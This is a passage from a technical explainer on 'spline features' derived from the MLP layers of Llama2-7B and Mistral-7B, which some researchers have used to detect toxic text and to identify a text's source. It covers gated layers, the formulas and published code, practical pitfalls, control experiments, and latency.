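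The slope of this neuron's contribution is $(x\cdot u_k)\,g_k + (x\cdot g_k)\,u_k$, which varies with the input. *Chaos in reason* (2026) derives the corresponding slope for a real SwiGLU layer. That slope depends on the values of both projections and on SiLU and its derivative. A gated layer has no equivalent of the fixed matrix $A_s$ in a ReLU layer.

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, starts from Balestriero and Baraniuk's spline theory and concludes that gated layers with ReLU gates are piecewise quadratic. The gate's hyperplanes still divide up the input space, but the resulting spline is not affine. To check whether trained networks benefit from the curvature, Queiruga fitted small networks with 1 to 50 neurons to a smooth function of one variable. As the parameter count $P$ grew, the error shrank roughly as $P^{-2.2}$ for ordinary ReLU networks and $P^{-3.1}$ for gated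 ones, close to the rates for linear and quadratic splines. Gated networks also did better on several problems with more inputs, though not on a data set of California house prices. All these networks had one hidden layer, so the rates may not carry over to language models.

The quadratic behaviour does show up in Llama2-7B, one of the models that Balestriero and colleagues tested. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the model's SwiGLU layers are the main source of the extremely large values that a few tokens have in the residual stream. If such a token's normalised vector points in a particular direction, certain layers square its component in that direction, which an affine map cannot do, and multiply the result by a large factor.

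The sign code also omits the sign of the second number. For the neuron with $g = (1,0)$ and $u = (0,1)$, the tokens $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ both switch the gate on, but the products are 3 and −3, so the neuron adds its output vector for one token and subtracts it for the other. Such cases are probably common. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weights in 12 models, including Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found that most neurons have nearly perpendicular gate and up-projection vectors, so knowing the sign of one number does little to help predict the sign of the other.

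Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this arrangement might be useful because a neuron can use two perpendicular vectors to detect the same concept. Both vectors can be similar to a third, as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are to $(1,1)$. In such a neuron, an "on" gate is only part of the evidence for the concept. For example, one OLMo-7B neuron promotes the word "well" when its gate and its second number both indicate that "well" is a likely continuation.

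Gating also seems to matter more than smoothness for how well a model predicts text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports the validation loss of small language models trained from scratch with different MLP layers:

| Activation function | Without gating | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.82 | 3.75 |
| GELU | 3.79 | 3.73 |
| SiLU | 3.80 | 3.73 |

Switching from ReLU to a smooth function lowers the loss by 0.02 or 0.03, and adding the gating product lowers it by 0.06 or 0.07. A gated layer may not need an activation function. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) notes that layers that only multiply the two projections perform about as well as SwiGLU. Such a layer has no on/off states, so a single quadratic map covers its whole input space.

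### Which claims survive

| Claim | ReLU | GELU or SiLU without gating | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input has a definite sign code | True | True | True |
| Regions are convex, and cones if there are no biases | True | True | True |
| An off neuron adds nothing to the output | True | False | False |
| The layer's slope can jump at a boundary | True | False | False |
| The map inside a region is affine | True | Approximately, if most pre-activations are large | False |

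The first two claims depend only on the signs of the pre-activations, so they hold for any activation function. Spline features rely only on these two claims, because a classifier receives summaries of signs and distances and never uses the matrices $A_s$. The features can therefore work even though the affine formula fails, but they lose part of their theoretical justification. In a ReLU layer, the sign code determines the map that the layer applies to a token. In a SwiGLU layer, the sign code gives the token's side of each gate hyperplane, but the map also depends on the sizes of the gate values and on the second projection.

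The boundaries also change meaning. SiLU and GELU are smooth at zero, so the layer's behavior does not change abruptly at a boundary. Zero is only the point at which half of the pre-activation passes through. A different threshold would give slightly different codes that describe the layer equally well.

Balestriero and colleagues also measure an MLP layer's expressivity by the number of regions that tokens can reach. Their upper bound on that number still holds for SwiGLU because it concerns only hyperplanes. But the number is a poor measure of what a gated layer can compute if a layer with a single region performs about as well.

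A trained model's performance depends on the magnitude of its large gate values as well as their signs. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the large positive gate outputs made trained SwiGLU models of two sizes worse, even though shrinking a positive gate output does not change which neurons in that layer are on.

### On/off states against full values in GPT-2 Small

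In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) compared on/off states with full activation values in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 transformer layers and 3,072 GELU neurons in each MLP layer. Balogh first found the linear map that best predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. The distance between this prediction and the actual output measures how much nonlinear processing a token receives.

Balogh then chose eight neurons in the last layer whose firing rates vary with how much nonlinear processing a token receives. A logistic regression used these neurons to predict whether a token was in the top 25% for nonlinear processing. It was right for 79.2% of tokens using only the neurons' on/off states and for 78.8% using their full activation values. The full values were better for predicting the length of the layer's output vector, explaining 36% of the variance compared with 22% for the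 on/off states.

The near tie in accuracy is not very impressive, because both versions are only about four percentage points more accurate than always answering "not in the top 25%", which would be right about 75% of the time. Balogh also selected the eight neurons for differences in how often they fire, which favours on/off states. The full values determine the on/off states, so they contain at least as much information. The slight advantage of the on/off states therefore means only that a linear classifier made somewhat better use of them.

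Balogh's definition of "on" also differs slightly from a sign code's. Balogh counts a neuron as on if its GELU output exceeds 0.1, which requires a pre-activation above about 0.18, so small positive pre-activations count as off.

A pattern among particular neurons is better evidence that on/off states carry information. Seven neurons in the last layer are on for most tokens. When all seven are on, an eighth neuron, number 2123, is on for 0.5% of tokens. When all seven are off, it is on for 94.7%, and the layer's output vector is 2.8 times as long on average. Removing the layer's output raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 10.1% for tokens with all seven neurons on and by 43.3% for tokens with none on. The pattern was absent from an untrained copy of the model, so training produced it.

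The share of neurons that are on is a crude summary that would barely reflect this pattern. If seven neurons switch off and one switches on, the share changes by 6 in 3,072, or 0.2 percentage points. Balogh's results therefore support the idea that sign codes are informative, but offer little support for averaging over a whole code. The results also concern how a layer processes a token, and a code that predicts this may not predict whether the text is toxic.

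Balogh did not find the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium and found only a weak one in GPT-2 Large. These results are weak evidence about the larger models, because Balogh examined neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small, and there is no reason to expect neurons with the same index to have the same role in separately trained models. Balogh did not test any SwiGLU models.

### How far one affine map goes

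In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) measured how well a single affine map can reproduce an MLP layer's output across all inputs. Whipp recorded each layer's inputs and outputs on Wikipedia text, fitted an affine map for each layer by least squares, and tested it on held-out tokens. The table gives the share of output variance that the map explained in three small 12-layer models. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m use GELU, and llama-160m uses SwiGLU.

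| MLP layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The share ranges from 0.22 to 0.996 in GPT-2 and from 0.37 to 0.98 in llama-160m. The activation function does not determine the share, since the two GELU models have very different profiles. The profiles hardly changed when Whipp repeated the measurement on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles.

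A score near 1 means that most of the output's variance depends little on which region the input is in. Even then, the sign code may be informative about the text, because it depends on the layer's input and not on what the layer does with it. The scores do not measure how well the formula with one affine map per region works. A ReLU layer, for which that formula is exact, could still score 0.22 if its maps differed greatly from region to region.

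The high scores should also be read with care, because outputs with large variance dominate them. In GPT-2's third layer, which scored 0.996, nearly all the explained variance lies in a single direction, and the affine map explains only 16% of the variance in the median entry of the output vector. In two layers of TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, it explained 4% to 7% of the total variance. TinyLlama is much closer in size to the models that Balestriero and colleagues used, so the high scores of some layers in the small models may not carry over to those models.

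Whipp also tested adding a simple quadratic term to the affine map. The median improvement was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. These small gains are consistent with the quadratic formula for gated layers, because Whipp fitted a single quadratic term, built from 16 products, for all inputs. A SwiGLU layer in llama-160m adds up 3,072 products, and the gates determine how much each contributes for a given token.

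Replacing a layer with a close affine fit can still worsen the model's predictions. In the first layer of llama-160m, the affine map explains 96% of the variance, but replacing the layer with it raised perplexity by 76 points. A direct test of the region picture would compare each token's actual output with the output of the ReLU map that its sign code selects or, in a SwiGLU model, the output of the hard-gated quadratic map. Neither Balogh nor Whipp made that comparison.

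## The seven statistics and how to compute them

The spline features begin with two numbers for each token at each MLP layer. One is the share of neurons that are on. If token $t$ enters a layer of $m$ neurons as the vector $x_t$, and $s_k(x_t)$ is entry $k$ of its sign code, the share is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k(x_t).$$

The other number is the boundary distance,

$$d_t = \min_k \frac{|h_k(x_t)|}{\lVert w_k\rVert},$$

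where $h_k$ is neuron $k$'s pre-activation and $w_k$ its weight vector. In a gated layer both come from the gate projection. The formula follows from the shape of the hyperplanes. The shortest path from a token to neuron $k$'s hyperplane runs along $w_k$, and a step of length $\ell$ in that direction changes the pre-activation by $\ell\,\lVert w_k\rVert$. The pre-activation therefore reaches zero after a distance of $|h_k|/\lVert w_k\rVert$. The smallest of these distances is how far the token can move in any direction before some neuron may switch.

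Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the same formula for whole networks, with the gradient of the pre-activation in place of the weight vector. In a single layer, the gradient equals the weight vector.

Balestriero and colleagues summarise the shares with four statistics and the distances with three. The last column of the table continues the four-neuron example with a prompt of two tokens, $(3,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. The tokens' shares are 0.75 and 0.5, and their distances are 1 and 0.707.

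| Feature | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean of $p_t$ over tokens | 0.625 |
| 2 | minimum of $p_t$ | 0.5 |
| 3 | maximum of $p_t$ | 0.75 |
| 4 | standard deviation of $p_t$ | 0.177 |
| 5 | minimum of $d_t$ | 0.707 |
| 6 | mean of $d_t$ | 0.854 |
| 7 | standard deviation of $d_t$ | 0.207 |

The 32 MLP layers of Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B yield 7 × 32 = 224 features per prompt, and the 80 layers of Llama2-70B yield 7 × 80 = 560. The count does not depend on the number of neurons in a layer.

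The paper's formulas average a sign function, which normally returns 1 or −1, while its code records 1 or 0. The average sign is $2p_t - 1$, so feature 1 in the example would be 0.25 under the formulas instead of 0.625. Both versions carry the same information, but a classifier trained on one will fail on the other.

### The published code

The preprint's abstract links to a code repository called SplineLLM, and its text includes the calculation as thirteen lines of PyTorch. A user can paste these lines into `LlamaMLP`, the Transformers library's class for Llama's MLP layer. The input is a three-dimensional array indexed by prompt in the batch, token in the prompt and entry in the token's vector.

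| Line | What it does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies the gate projection to every token | (3, 2, 4, −2) and (−2, 2, −1, 3) |
| 2 | Computes the length of each neuron's weight vector | 1, 2, 1.414, 1.414 |
| 3 | Divides the absolute pre-activations by these lengths and keeps the smallest ratio for each token | 1 and 0.707 |
| 4 | Takes the smallest of these over the tokens | 0.707 |
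| 5 | Compares each pre-activation with zero and averages over neurons | 0.75 and 0.5 |
| 6 | Averages these shares over the tokens | 0.625 |
| 7–13 | Assigns the seven features, computing the remaining statistics over tokens | the seven values above |

For the token $(3,1)$, the ratios in line 3 are 3, 1, 2.83 and 1.41, so neuron 2 is the nearest to switching. Neuron 4's pre-activation has the same absolute value as neuron 2's, but neuron 2 is nearer because its weight vector is longer. Without the division in line 3, a model could have small "distances" merely because its weights are small.

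Line 9 of the preprint's listing has a typo, `amix` for `amax`, that causes an error if the code is copied unchanged. The listing also leaves the results in local variables, so the user has to add a line that saves them. The model already computes the gate projection, so an implementation can reuse that result instead of repeating line 1. The lengths in line 2 depend only on the weights, so the code needs to compute them only once.

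Real shares tend to be well below those in the example. *Mixture-of-Channels* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plotted gate pre-activations from several layers of a Llama 2 model and found that about 70% were negative, so a typical share in those layers is around 0.3.

### What the averages discard

A 100-token prompt produces about 1.1 million on/off entries at each layer of Llama2-7B. The seven features don't record which neuron each entry belongs to. For example, the tokens $(-2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ point in opposite directions, and their codes are off-on-off-on and on-off-on-off, so no neuron is on for both. Yet each token has a share of 0.5 and a distance of 0.707. A prompt made only of the first token has the same features as an equally long prompt made only of the second.

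Likewise, in a large layer, the share of neurons that are on does not change if a neuron that responds to insults switches on and one that responds to thanks switches off. The features can reflect toxicity only if it changes how many neurons are on, how much that number varies between tokens, or how close tokens come to a boundary.

The toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) keeps the information that spline features drop. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few active features. It identifies features that fire much more often on toxic text than on clean text. Someone checking a flagged text can then see which of these features fired, an explanation that a raised average share in layer 12 doesn't provide.

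The features also discard the order of the tokens, because means, extremes and standard deviations do not depend on order. Attention has already mixed earlier words into each token's vector, though, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" will usually still have different features. The features do not record which word caused an extreme value, or whether the tokens with many neurons on are also the ones close to a boundary.

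Averaging over tokens dilutes short passages. A 20-token insult in a 1,000-token document has 2% of the weight in the mean share. The minimum or maximum reflects the insult only if one of its tokens has a more extreme value than every token in the rest of the document.

The share of neurons that are on is precise because it is computed from thousands of neurons. If each of 11,008 neurons were on with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the share would have a standard deviation of only about 0.44 percentage points. Real neurons are correlated, so the actual variation is probably larger. Still, if one kind of text consistently switches on slightly more neurons, the difference could be easy to detect, especially after averaging over a whole prompt.

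### How close the nearest boundary is

Random hyperplanes give a rough idea of the distances to expect. Suppose a layer has $m$ hyperplanes through the origin, with independent random directions, and let $r$ be the root-mean-square size of the input's entries. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the signed distance from the input to one hyperplane is then close to a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $r$. The probability that the input lies within a small distance $\delta$ of that hyperplane is about $0.80\,\delta/r$. For all $m$ hyperplanes together,

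$$P(d_t > \delta) \approx e^{-0.80\,m\delta/r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[d_t] \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\frac{r}{m} \approx 1.25\,\frac{r}{m}.$$

With 11,008 neurons and $r = 1$, the average boundary distance is about 0.0001. There are so many boundaries that every token is very near one.

Trained weights are not random, and the signed distances may have a negative mean, but this changes the estimate little. If only 30% of the distances are above zero, their density at zero is about 13% below its peak, and the estimate rises by about 15%. Hanin and Rolnick also provide some evidence that the $1/m$ pattern survives training. They trained ReLU networks on images of handwritten digits and measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between roughly 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons. Their networks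 were far smaller than a language model, so this supports the order of magnitude but not the exact constant.

The estimate helps explain why Balestriero and colleagues found the minimum distance marginally less informative than the other six features when they tested each alone. In the random model, $d_t$ follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The minimum over $T$ tokens is also exponential, with mean $1.25\,r/(mT)$, or about 0.000001 for a prompt of 100 tokens. Its standard deviation also equals its mean, so a longer prompt makes the minimum smaller but no more reliable. Feature 6 averages the distances instead, and over 100 independent tokens its standard deviation is 10% of its mean.

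The minimum distance was only marginally worse, which is harder to explain. Prompt length may be part of the reason, since $T$ appears in the denominator. If the 32 layers of Llama2-7B behaved like independent random layers with known $r$, we could estimate the number of tokens in a prompt to within about 18% from their minimum distances. A classifier could use this to tell short questions from long documents without any information about their content.

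The distances are also sensitive to numerical precision. Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic. In the common format bfloat16, rounding the entries of the input vector shifts its distance from a typical hyperplane by about $0.0015\,r$, more than ten times the average boundary distance. A 16-bit run and a 32-bit run of the same prompt will therefore often give different nearest boundaries and different distances to them. Rounding affects the shares much less, because by the same estimate it switches only about five of the 11,008 neurons.

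### Traps in practice

**Padding.** To process several prompts at once, software extends the shorter ones with filler tokens. An attention mask keeps the real tokens from attending to the filler, but the MLP layer still processes it, and the published code includes it in every statistic. Suppose the example prompt gets two filler tokens that enter the layer as $(1,3)$. All four neurons are on for that vector, so the mean share rises from 0.625 to 0.8125 and the maximum from 0.75 to 1. Since the amount of filler depends on the longest prompt in the batch, the same comment can have different features in different batches. `LlamaMLP` receives the token vectors but not the mask, so avoiding this requires passing in the mask or running prompts one at a time.

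**One-token inputs.** By default, PyTorch's *torch.std* divides by the number of values minus one, so a single token leads to zero divided by zero, and features 4 and 7 become NaN ("not a number"), as discussed in the forum thread *Std of single element tensor is nan*. Scikit-learn's logistic regression rejects NaN values. An ordinary prompt has at least two tokens because Llama's tokenizer normally puts a marker before the text. But during text generation, the model usually processes one new token at a time, so feature code left inside the MLP layer will produce NaN values.

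Setting PyTorch's `correction` option to zero avoids the error, because the function then divides by the number of values, as NumPy does by default. But this setting also changes the feature values. In the example, features 4 and 7 would be 0.125 and 0.146 instead of 0.177 and 0.207. The difference is large for very short prompts and negligible for long ones.

Llama's opening marker, the first token, has the same vector in every prompt, so at a given layer it always contributes the same share and distance. If its share is the lowest in some layer, feature 2 is constant there and carries no information.

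The marker can also distort the standard deviation. If the other $T-1$ tokens all have the same share and the marker's share differs from it by $\Delta$, feature 4 equals $|\Delta|/\sqrt{T}$. With $\Delta = 0.2$, that is 0.04 for a prompt of 25 tokens and 0.01 for one of 400. Some of the apparent variation between tokens would then reflect prompt length.

The first token is likely to be an outlier. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traced extreme residual stream values to SwiGLU layers. These values occur mainly on first tokens and on some full stops and line breaks. In Llama2-7B, the second MLP layer creates them and the 31st cancels them. In between, normalisation turns all the affected tokens into nearly the same vector. These tokens must therefore have similar pre-activations from the third MLP layer to the 31st, whatever the text is about. If a text has many affected full stops, its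 averages will be pulled towards the values this vector produces.

Leaving out the marker would not solve the problem, because the next token would take its place. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama2-7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of them developed extreme values. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, which has no opening marker. After the seventh layer, the first token's vector pointed in almost the same direction for inputs from different tasks. A simple remedy is to run the prompt as usual and exclude the first position when computing the seven statistics, though this would still include any affected full stops and line breaks.

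Features 2 and 3 are extremes, so they drift with prompt length, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain an unusual token. If the shares were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 tokens, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The expected minimum would be the same distance below the mean. Balestriero and colleagues cut texts off at 1,024 tokens, which limits the drift, but it can still be substantial among short comments. Training a classifier on the token count alone is an easy way to find out how much of a result length can explain.

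**Distances after normalisation.** Balestriero and colleagues note that most of their features do not depend on the length of the input vector. The exceptions are the distances (features 5 to 7), which the code computes after normalisation.

The difference can be large. RMSNorm without gains would divide $(3,1)$ by 2.24 and $(-2,1)$ by 1.58. Both tokens would then be 0.447 from their nearest boundary, so features 5 and 6 would be 0.447 and feature 7 would be zero. In effect, the distance after this kind of normalisation depends only on the angle between the token's vector and the nearest hyperplane.

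Learned gains bring back some variation in length, since a vector comes out longer if its large entries are multiplied by large gains. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B's seventh layer, the normalisation before the MLP layer makes the first token's vector much longer than the other tokens' vectors. The first token's distances from all the hyperplanes in that layer grow in proportion. The typical length also depends on the layer's gains, so a distance of 0.0001 need not mean the same thing in two layers.

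The published code ignores the up-projection, the second number that each gated neuron computes. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) notes that a neuron whose up-projection is zero has no output, however large its gate value. Such a neuron can still count as on in the spline features.

Researchers who want to speed up language models have a good reason to rely on the gate alone. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) explains that the product of the two numbers contains information from both, but computing it requires both projections, so it can't save the work of either. A toxicity detector that runs the whole layer anyway could use the product with almost no extra computation. Counting the positive products would probably not help, because their share was close to 50% in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A feature based on the products would have to use their sizes.

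Shares are typically a few tenths, while boundary distances may be around 0.0001. Scikit-learn's logistic regression penalises large coefficients by default, and a feature that varies by 0.0001 needs a coefficient in the thousands to have much effect on a prediction. Unless the user first rescales every feature to a similar spread, the penalty can leave the three distance features with almost no influence on the classifier.

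## Training a classifier: text domains, layers and cost

To train a classifier, Balestriero and colleagues ran each prompt through the unchanged language model and recorded the seven features at every MLP layer. They truncated prompts to 1,024 tokens to save computation. They used the chat version of Llama2-7B, which Meta tuned with human feedback, and added Mistral-7B, which had no such tuning, to check that the results did not depend on the tuning.

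Balestriero and colleagues trained on 70% of the prompts and tested on the other 30%, using one of two standard classifiers from scikit-learn. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the mean share of "on" neurons in layer 3 exceeds some value. They kept the default settings for both classifiers without tuning, so a lucky choice of settings is unlikely to explain high scores.

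The experiments with few labels used self-training. The classifier learns from the labelled prompts and then predicts the classes of the unlabelled ones. Predictions with a high enough probability (scikit-learn's default threshold is 75%) become labels for another round of training. In the "1% labels" setting, the classifier starts with 1,564 labelled prompts but also uses 154,881 unlabelled ones.

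### Naming a text's source

The experiment that best shows what the features capture trains a classifier to identify a prompt's source, using no text labelled toxic. The seven sources are mathematics, legal documents, computer code, biomedical abstracts, patents, Dolly questions and clean Jigsaw comments. Each ROC-AUC score is computed with one source as the positive class and the other six as the negative class. The table gives logistic regression results for four of the sources, in percent, averaged over five runs.

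| Source | Test prompts | Labelled prompts in the 1% setting | Llama2-7B, all labels | Llama2-7B, 1% | Mistral-7B, all labels | Mistral-7B, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63 | 1 | 100.00 | 99.31 | 100.00 | 99.97 |
| Code | 621 | 15 | 99.76 | 98.60 | 99.76 | 98.09 |
| Dolly questions | 4,503 | 105 | 99.63 | 98.18 | 99.14 | 94.45 |
| Clean Jigsaw comments | 60,325 | 1,407 | 99.33 | 96.11 | 98.68 | 89.87 |

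The other three sources gave similar results. Biomedical abstracts reached 99.9% on both models with all labels. Using only 1% of the labels lowered the score for legal documents from 99.87% to 99.60% on Llama2-7B, and for patents from 99.79% to 94.83% on Mistral-7B.

Logistic regression did better than the random forest on the harder sources. For clean Jigsaw comments on Mistral-7B, the forest scored 94.62%, about four points below logistic regression. A weighted sum of the features is therefore enough to separate the sources, and the forest's more complicated combinations of features did not help.

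The mathematics scores are based on only 63 test prompts. Each prompt carries 1.6% of the score, so ranking a single one below 43% of the other texts would lower a perfect score to 99.31%. In the 1% setting, the classifier trains on one labelled mathematics prompt, four legal documents and nine patents. Its success with so few labels suggests that these texts form tight, well-separated groups, but the exact figures could easily change with different labelled examples.

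Clean Jigsaw comments, which come from Wikipedia, also make up 90% of the mixture, so a score for patents mostly measures how well the classifier tells patents from these comments, which is easy. On Mistral-7B, the score of 99.79% means that an average patent ranks below about 140 of the 66,670 other test prompts. The test set has only 169 legal documents, so the classifier could confuse most of them with patents and still get this score. A table of which sources the classifier mistakes for which would be more informative.

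The score for clean Jigsaw comments is the hardest of the seven to do well on, because two-thirds of the comparison texts are Dolly questions, which are also short and written in everyday English. This score also drops the most when labels are scarce. The classifier then has plenty of labelled comments, but only 157 labelled prompts from the other six sources combined.

### Early layers and single features

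Balestriero and colleagues repeated the experiment with one feature at a time and with different numbers of layers. Mathematics was easy to detect with any single feature from any layer, which they attributed to the nature of its tokens. For the other sources, the features of the first few layers were enough for almost perfect scores. Each of the seven features also worked on its own, though the minimum boundary distance did slightly worse than the rest. They ran the same comparison with random forests and on Mistral-7B.

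A feature that works on its own may still add little to the other six. For instance, the mean share and the maximum share both rise if a text contains many tokens that switch on a lot of neurons. Scikit-learn's default penalty, which handicaps the boundary distances, also matters less when a distance feature is used alone, because ROC-AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the texts, and even a tiny coefficient produces a ranking.

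The success of the early layers is a clue to what the features measure. A token's vector enters the first MLP layer after only one attention layer, so it still depends mainly on which token it is. As a simplification, suppose it depends on nothing else. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary then has a fixed share $p(v)$ of neurons that it switches on. If $f_v$ is the fraction of the prompt's tokens that are $v$, feature 1 becomes

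$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \sum_v f_v\,p(v),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. This is a weighted word count. If brackets and indentation had a share of 0.35 and ordinary words 0.30, a code file in which 40% of tokens were brackets and indentation would average 0.32, and a page of prose would average 0.30. Feature 6, the mean boundary distance, works the same way, and the extremes depend only on which tokens occur at least once. Attention makes the real features more sensitive to context than this, increasingly so in later layers. But if the early layers are nearly sufficient, the task may not need much context.

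### Do the features reflect content or surface form?

The seven sources differ in formatting and length as well as subject. Code has its own punctuation and line breaks, legal documents often exceed the 1,024-token limit, and a Dolly question may be a single sentence. Several of the features change with text length, and all of them depend on which tokens appear. A classifier could therefore identify the source almost perfectly from token type, formatting and length.

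Other summary statistics of a model's internal vectors also vary with the kind of text. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three such statistics, two of which other researchers had proposed as signs of wrong answers. They ran Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on correct and incorrect answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and counting words. One statistic, the hidden score, measures how widely a text's token vectors spread out. It separated correct from badly wrong multiplication answers with a ROC-AUC of 0.92, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.57 on the three kinds of question together, partly because its typical value differed so much between them.

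Yeats and colleagues largely removed this effect by comparing each answer with copies in which they had changed the number slightly. The hidden score's ROC-AUC on the combined questions rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the smallest errors. The result shows that a geometric statistic can vary much more with the kind of text than with the property of interest, although these statistics are not the spline features and the questions followed rigid templates.

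Balestriero and colleagues did not run controls to separate content from surface form. The easiest would be to train a classifier on prompt length alone.

A stronger control uses token or word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes one for classifiers that detect unsafe prompts from a model's internal vectors. It trains a logistic regression on how often each word occurs in the prompt, with less weight on words that are common everywhere, and another classifier on characters. All the classifiers are trained on the same 450 prompts and are also tested on 2,474 prompts from other collections. This second test matters because a classifier that has learned patterns specific to one collection will probably do worse on another. An equivalent test for the spline features would be to train on GitHub code and Wikipedia comments and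 test on code and comments from other websites.

If a word-count classifier performed as well as one trained on the spline features, the experiment would give no evidence that the features contain more than word counts, though it would not rule that out. The features would still be a compact summary, with 224 numbers instead of one for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama2-7B's vocabulary.

Training the classifier on features from an untrained network would test whether the learned regions matter. With random weights, each of the 11,008 neurons in a Llama2-7B layer is on for about half of all tokens. If the neurons are independent, the share that are on has a standard deviation of about 0.48 percentage points from token to token. Each token would have its own arbitrary share, so the mean over a prompt would be a randomly weighted word count. The 32 layers would provide many such counts, which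 might be enough to distinguish code from comments without any learned regions.

Experiments with other features show that random networks preserve some information. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for interpretable features in small groups of a model's raw dimensions, both in trained models and in models with random weights. In Mistral-7B, the average ROC-AUC was 0.844 with trained weights and 0.679 with random ones. The paper attributes the random-weight score's margin above 0.5 to similarities between token vectors that survive random layers. Almost none of the features in the random models were good enough to count as discoveries, so training clearly mattered in these experiments.

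A randomised control can either keep the trained token vectors or randomise them along with the transformer layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) keeps them and randomises only the layers. Much of the information about parts of speech was already in the token vectors and survived the random layers. For spatial information, a linear readout from the last random layer still explained about 38% of the variance, although the trained model did significantly better. For the spline features, this control would show how much the trained layers add to the information in the token vectors. Randomising the token vectors as well would show how much a classifier can do with token identity alone.

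One could also change a text's wording while keeping its subject. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses this approach on features that seem to respond to reasoning. It first inserts typical tokens into other texts to check whether these alone activate a feature. If they don't, a language model writes texts without reasoning that imitate the suspected wording, and texts with reasoning that avoid it. None of the 248 features analysed tracked reasoning itself. A similar test for domain classification could spell out equations in words, remove the indentation from code or put a patent's claims into casual English. If the predicted source changed, the features would be tracking the text's form.

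For sorting documents, it may not matter which explanation is right, because code does look different from prose. But it matters if someone takes the high scores as evidence that the features capture meaning, or expects the features to work on a property with no typical format.

### Reading out after three layers

Since the early layers carry so much of the information, a detector can stop there. To get the features of the first three MLP layers, a program runs the text through the start of the model and skips the other 29 layers. This leaves 21 features, which Balestriero and colleagues give to a random forest. The shortcut lowers the score for toxicity by several points but greatly reduces the reported time per text:

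| Model | All 32 layers, logistic regression | First 3 layers, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.061 s | 0.005 s |
| Mistral-7B | 0.066 s | 0.006 s |

It is unclear whether these times include the forward pass (running the text through the language model). Balestriero and colleagues variously call them latency, inference time and feature computation time, and do not name the hardware. Using about a tenth of the layers takes about a tenth of the time, but this would be true of both the forward pass and the feature calculations, so the ratio between the columns does not show which is included.

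The reported times probably include the forward pass. The full Llama2-7B run takes about 1.9 milliseconds per layer, and a modern data-centre GPU would need around two milliseconds to run a full layer on 1,024 tokens. Calculating the seven features for that many tokens should take well under a millisecond per layer on such a GPU, even if the code repeats the gate projection. That projection holds about 22% of the weights in a Llama2-7B layer, so repeating it takes roughly a fifth as much computation as the full layer. On slower hardware, however, the feature calculations alone could account for the reported times.

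The comparison with other detectors depends on whether the times for the spline features include the language model's forward pass. The two detectors based on DistilBERT, a small language model with six layers, took 0.005 seconds per text, the same time reported for a three-layer spline detector. The DistilBERT times must include a forward pass, because those detectors have no output without one. If the spline times left it out, the three-layer spline detector would take longer than 0.005 seconds in total.

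The extra computation depends on where the detector runs. A chatbot that processes the user's prompt with Llama2-7B has already run the forward pass, so the features add little work. A linear probe on the same model has the same advantage. A separate filter has to run the model just to detect toxicity. Three layers of Llama2-7B and its table of token vectors contain about 740 million weights, or 1.5 gigabytes in 16-bit format, compared with 13.5 gigabytes for the whole model. That is manageable, but still several times larger than DistilBERT.

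### Later work

Two of the three authors, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, next applied the region view to reasoning. In their 2024 paper, they argue that a model reasons better when its MLP layers have more regions available. They use a form of intrinsic dimension instead of the seven features. It counts, over all attention heads, the tokens that receive more than a threshold amount of a given token's attention. When this count is higher, the input to the MLP layer can vary in more directions, and hyperplanes can cut a higher-dimensional space into more regions.

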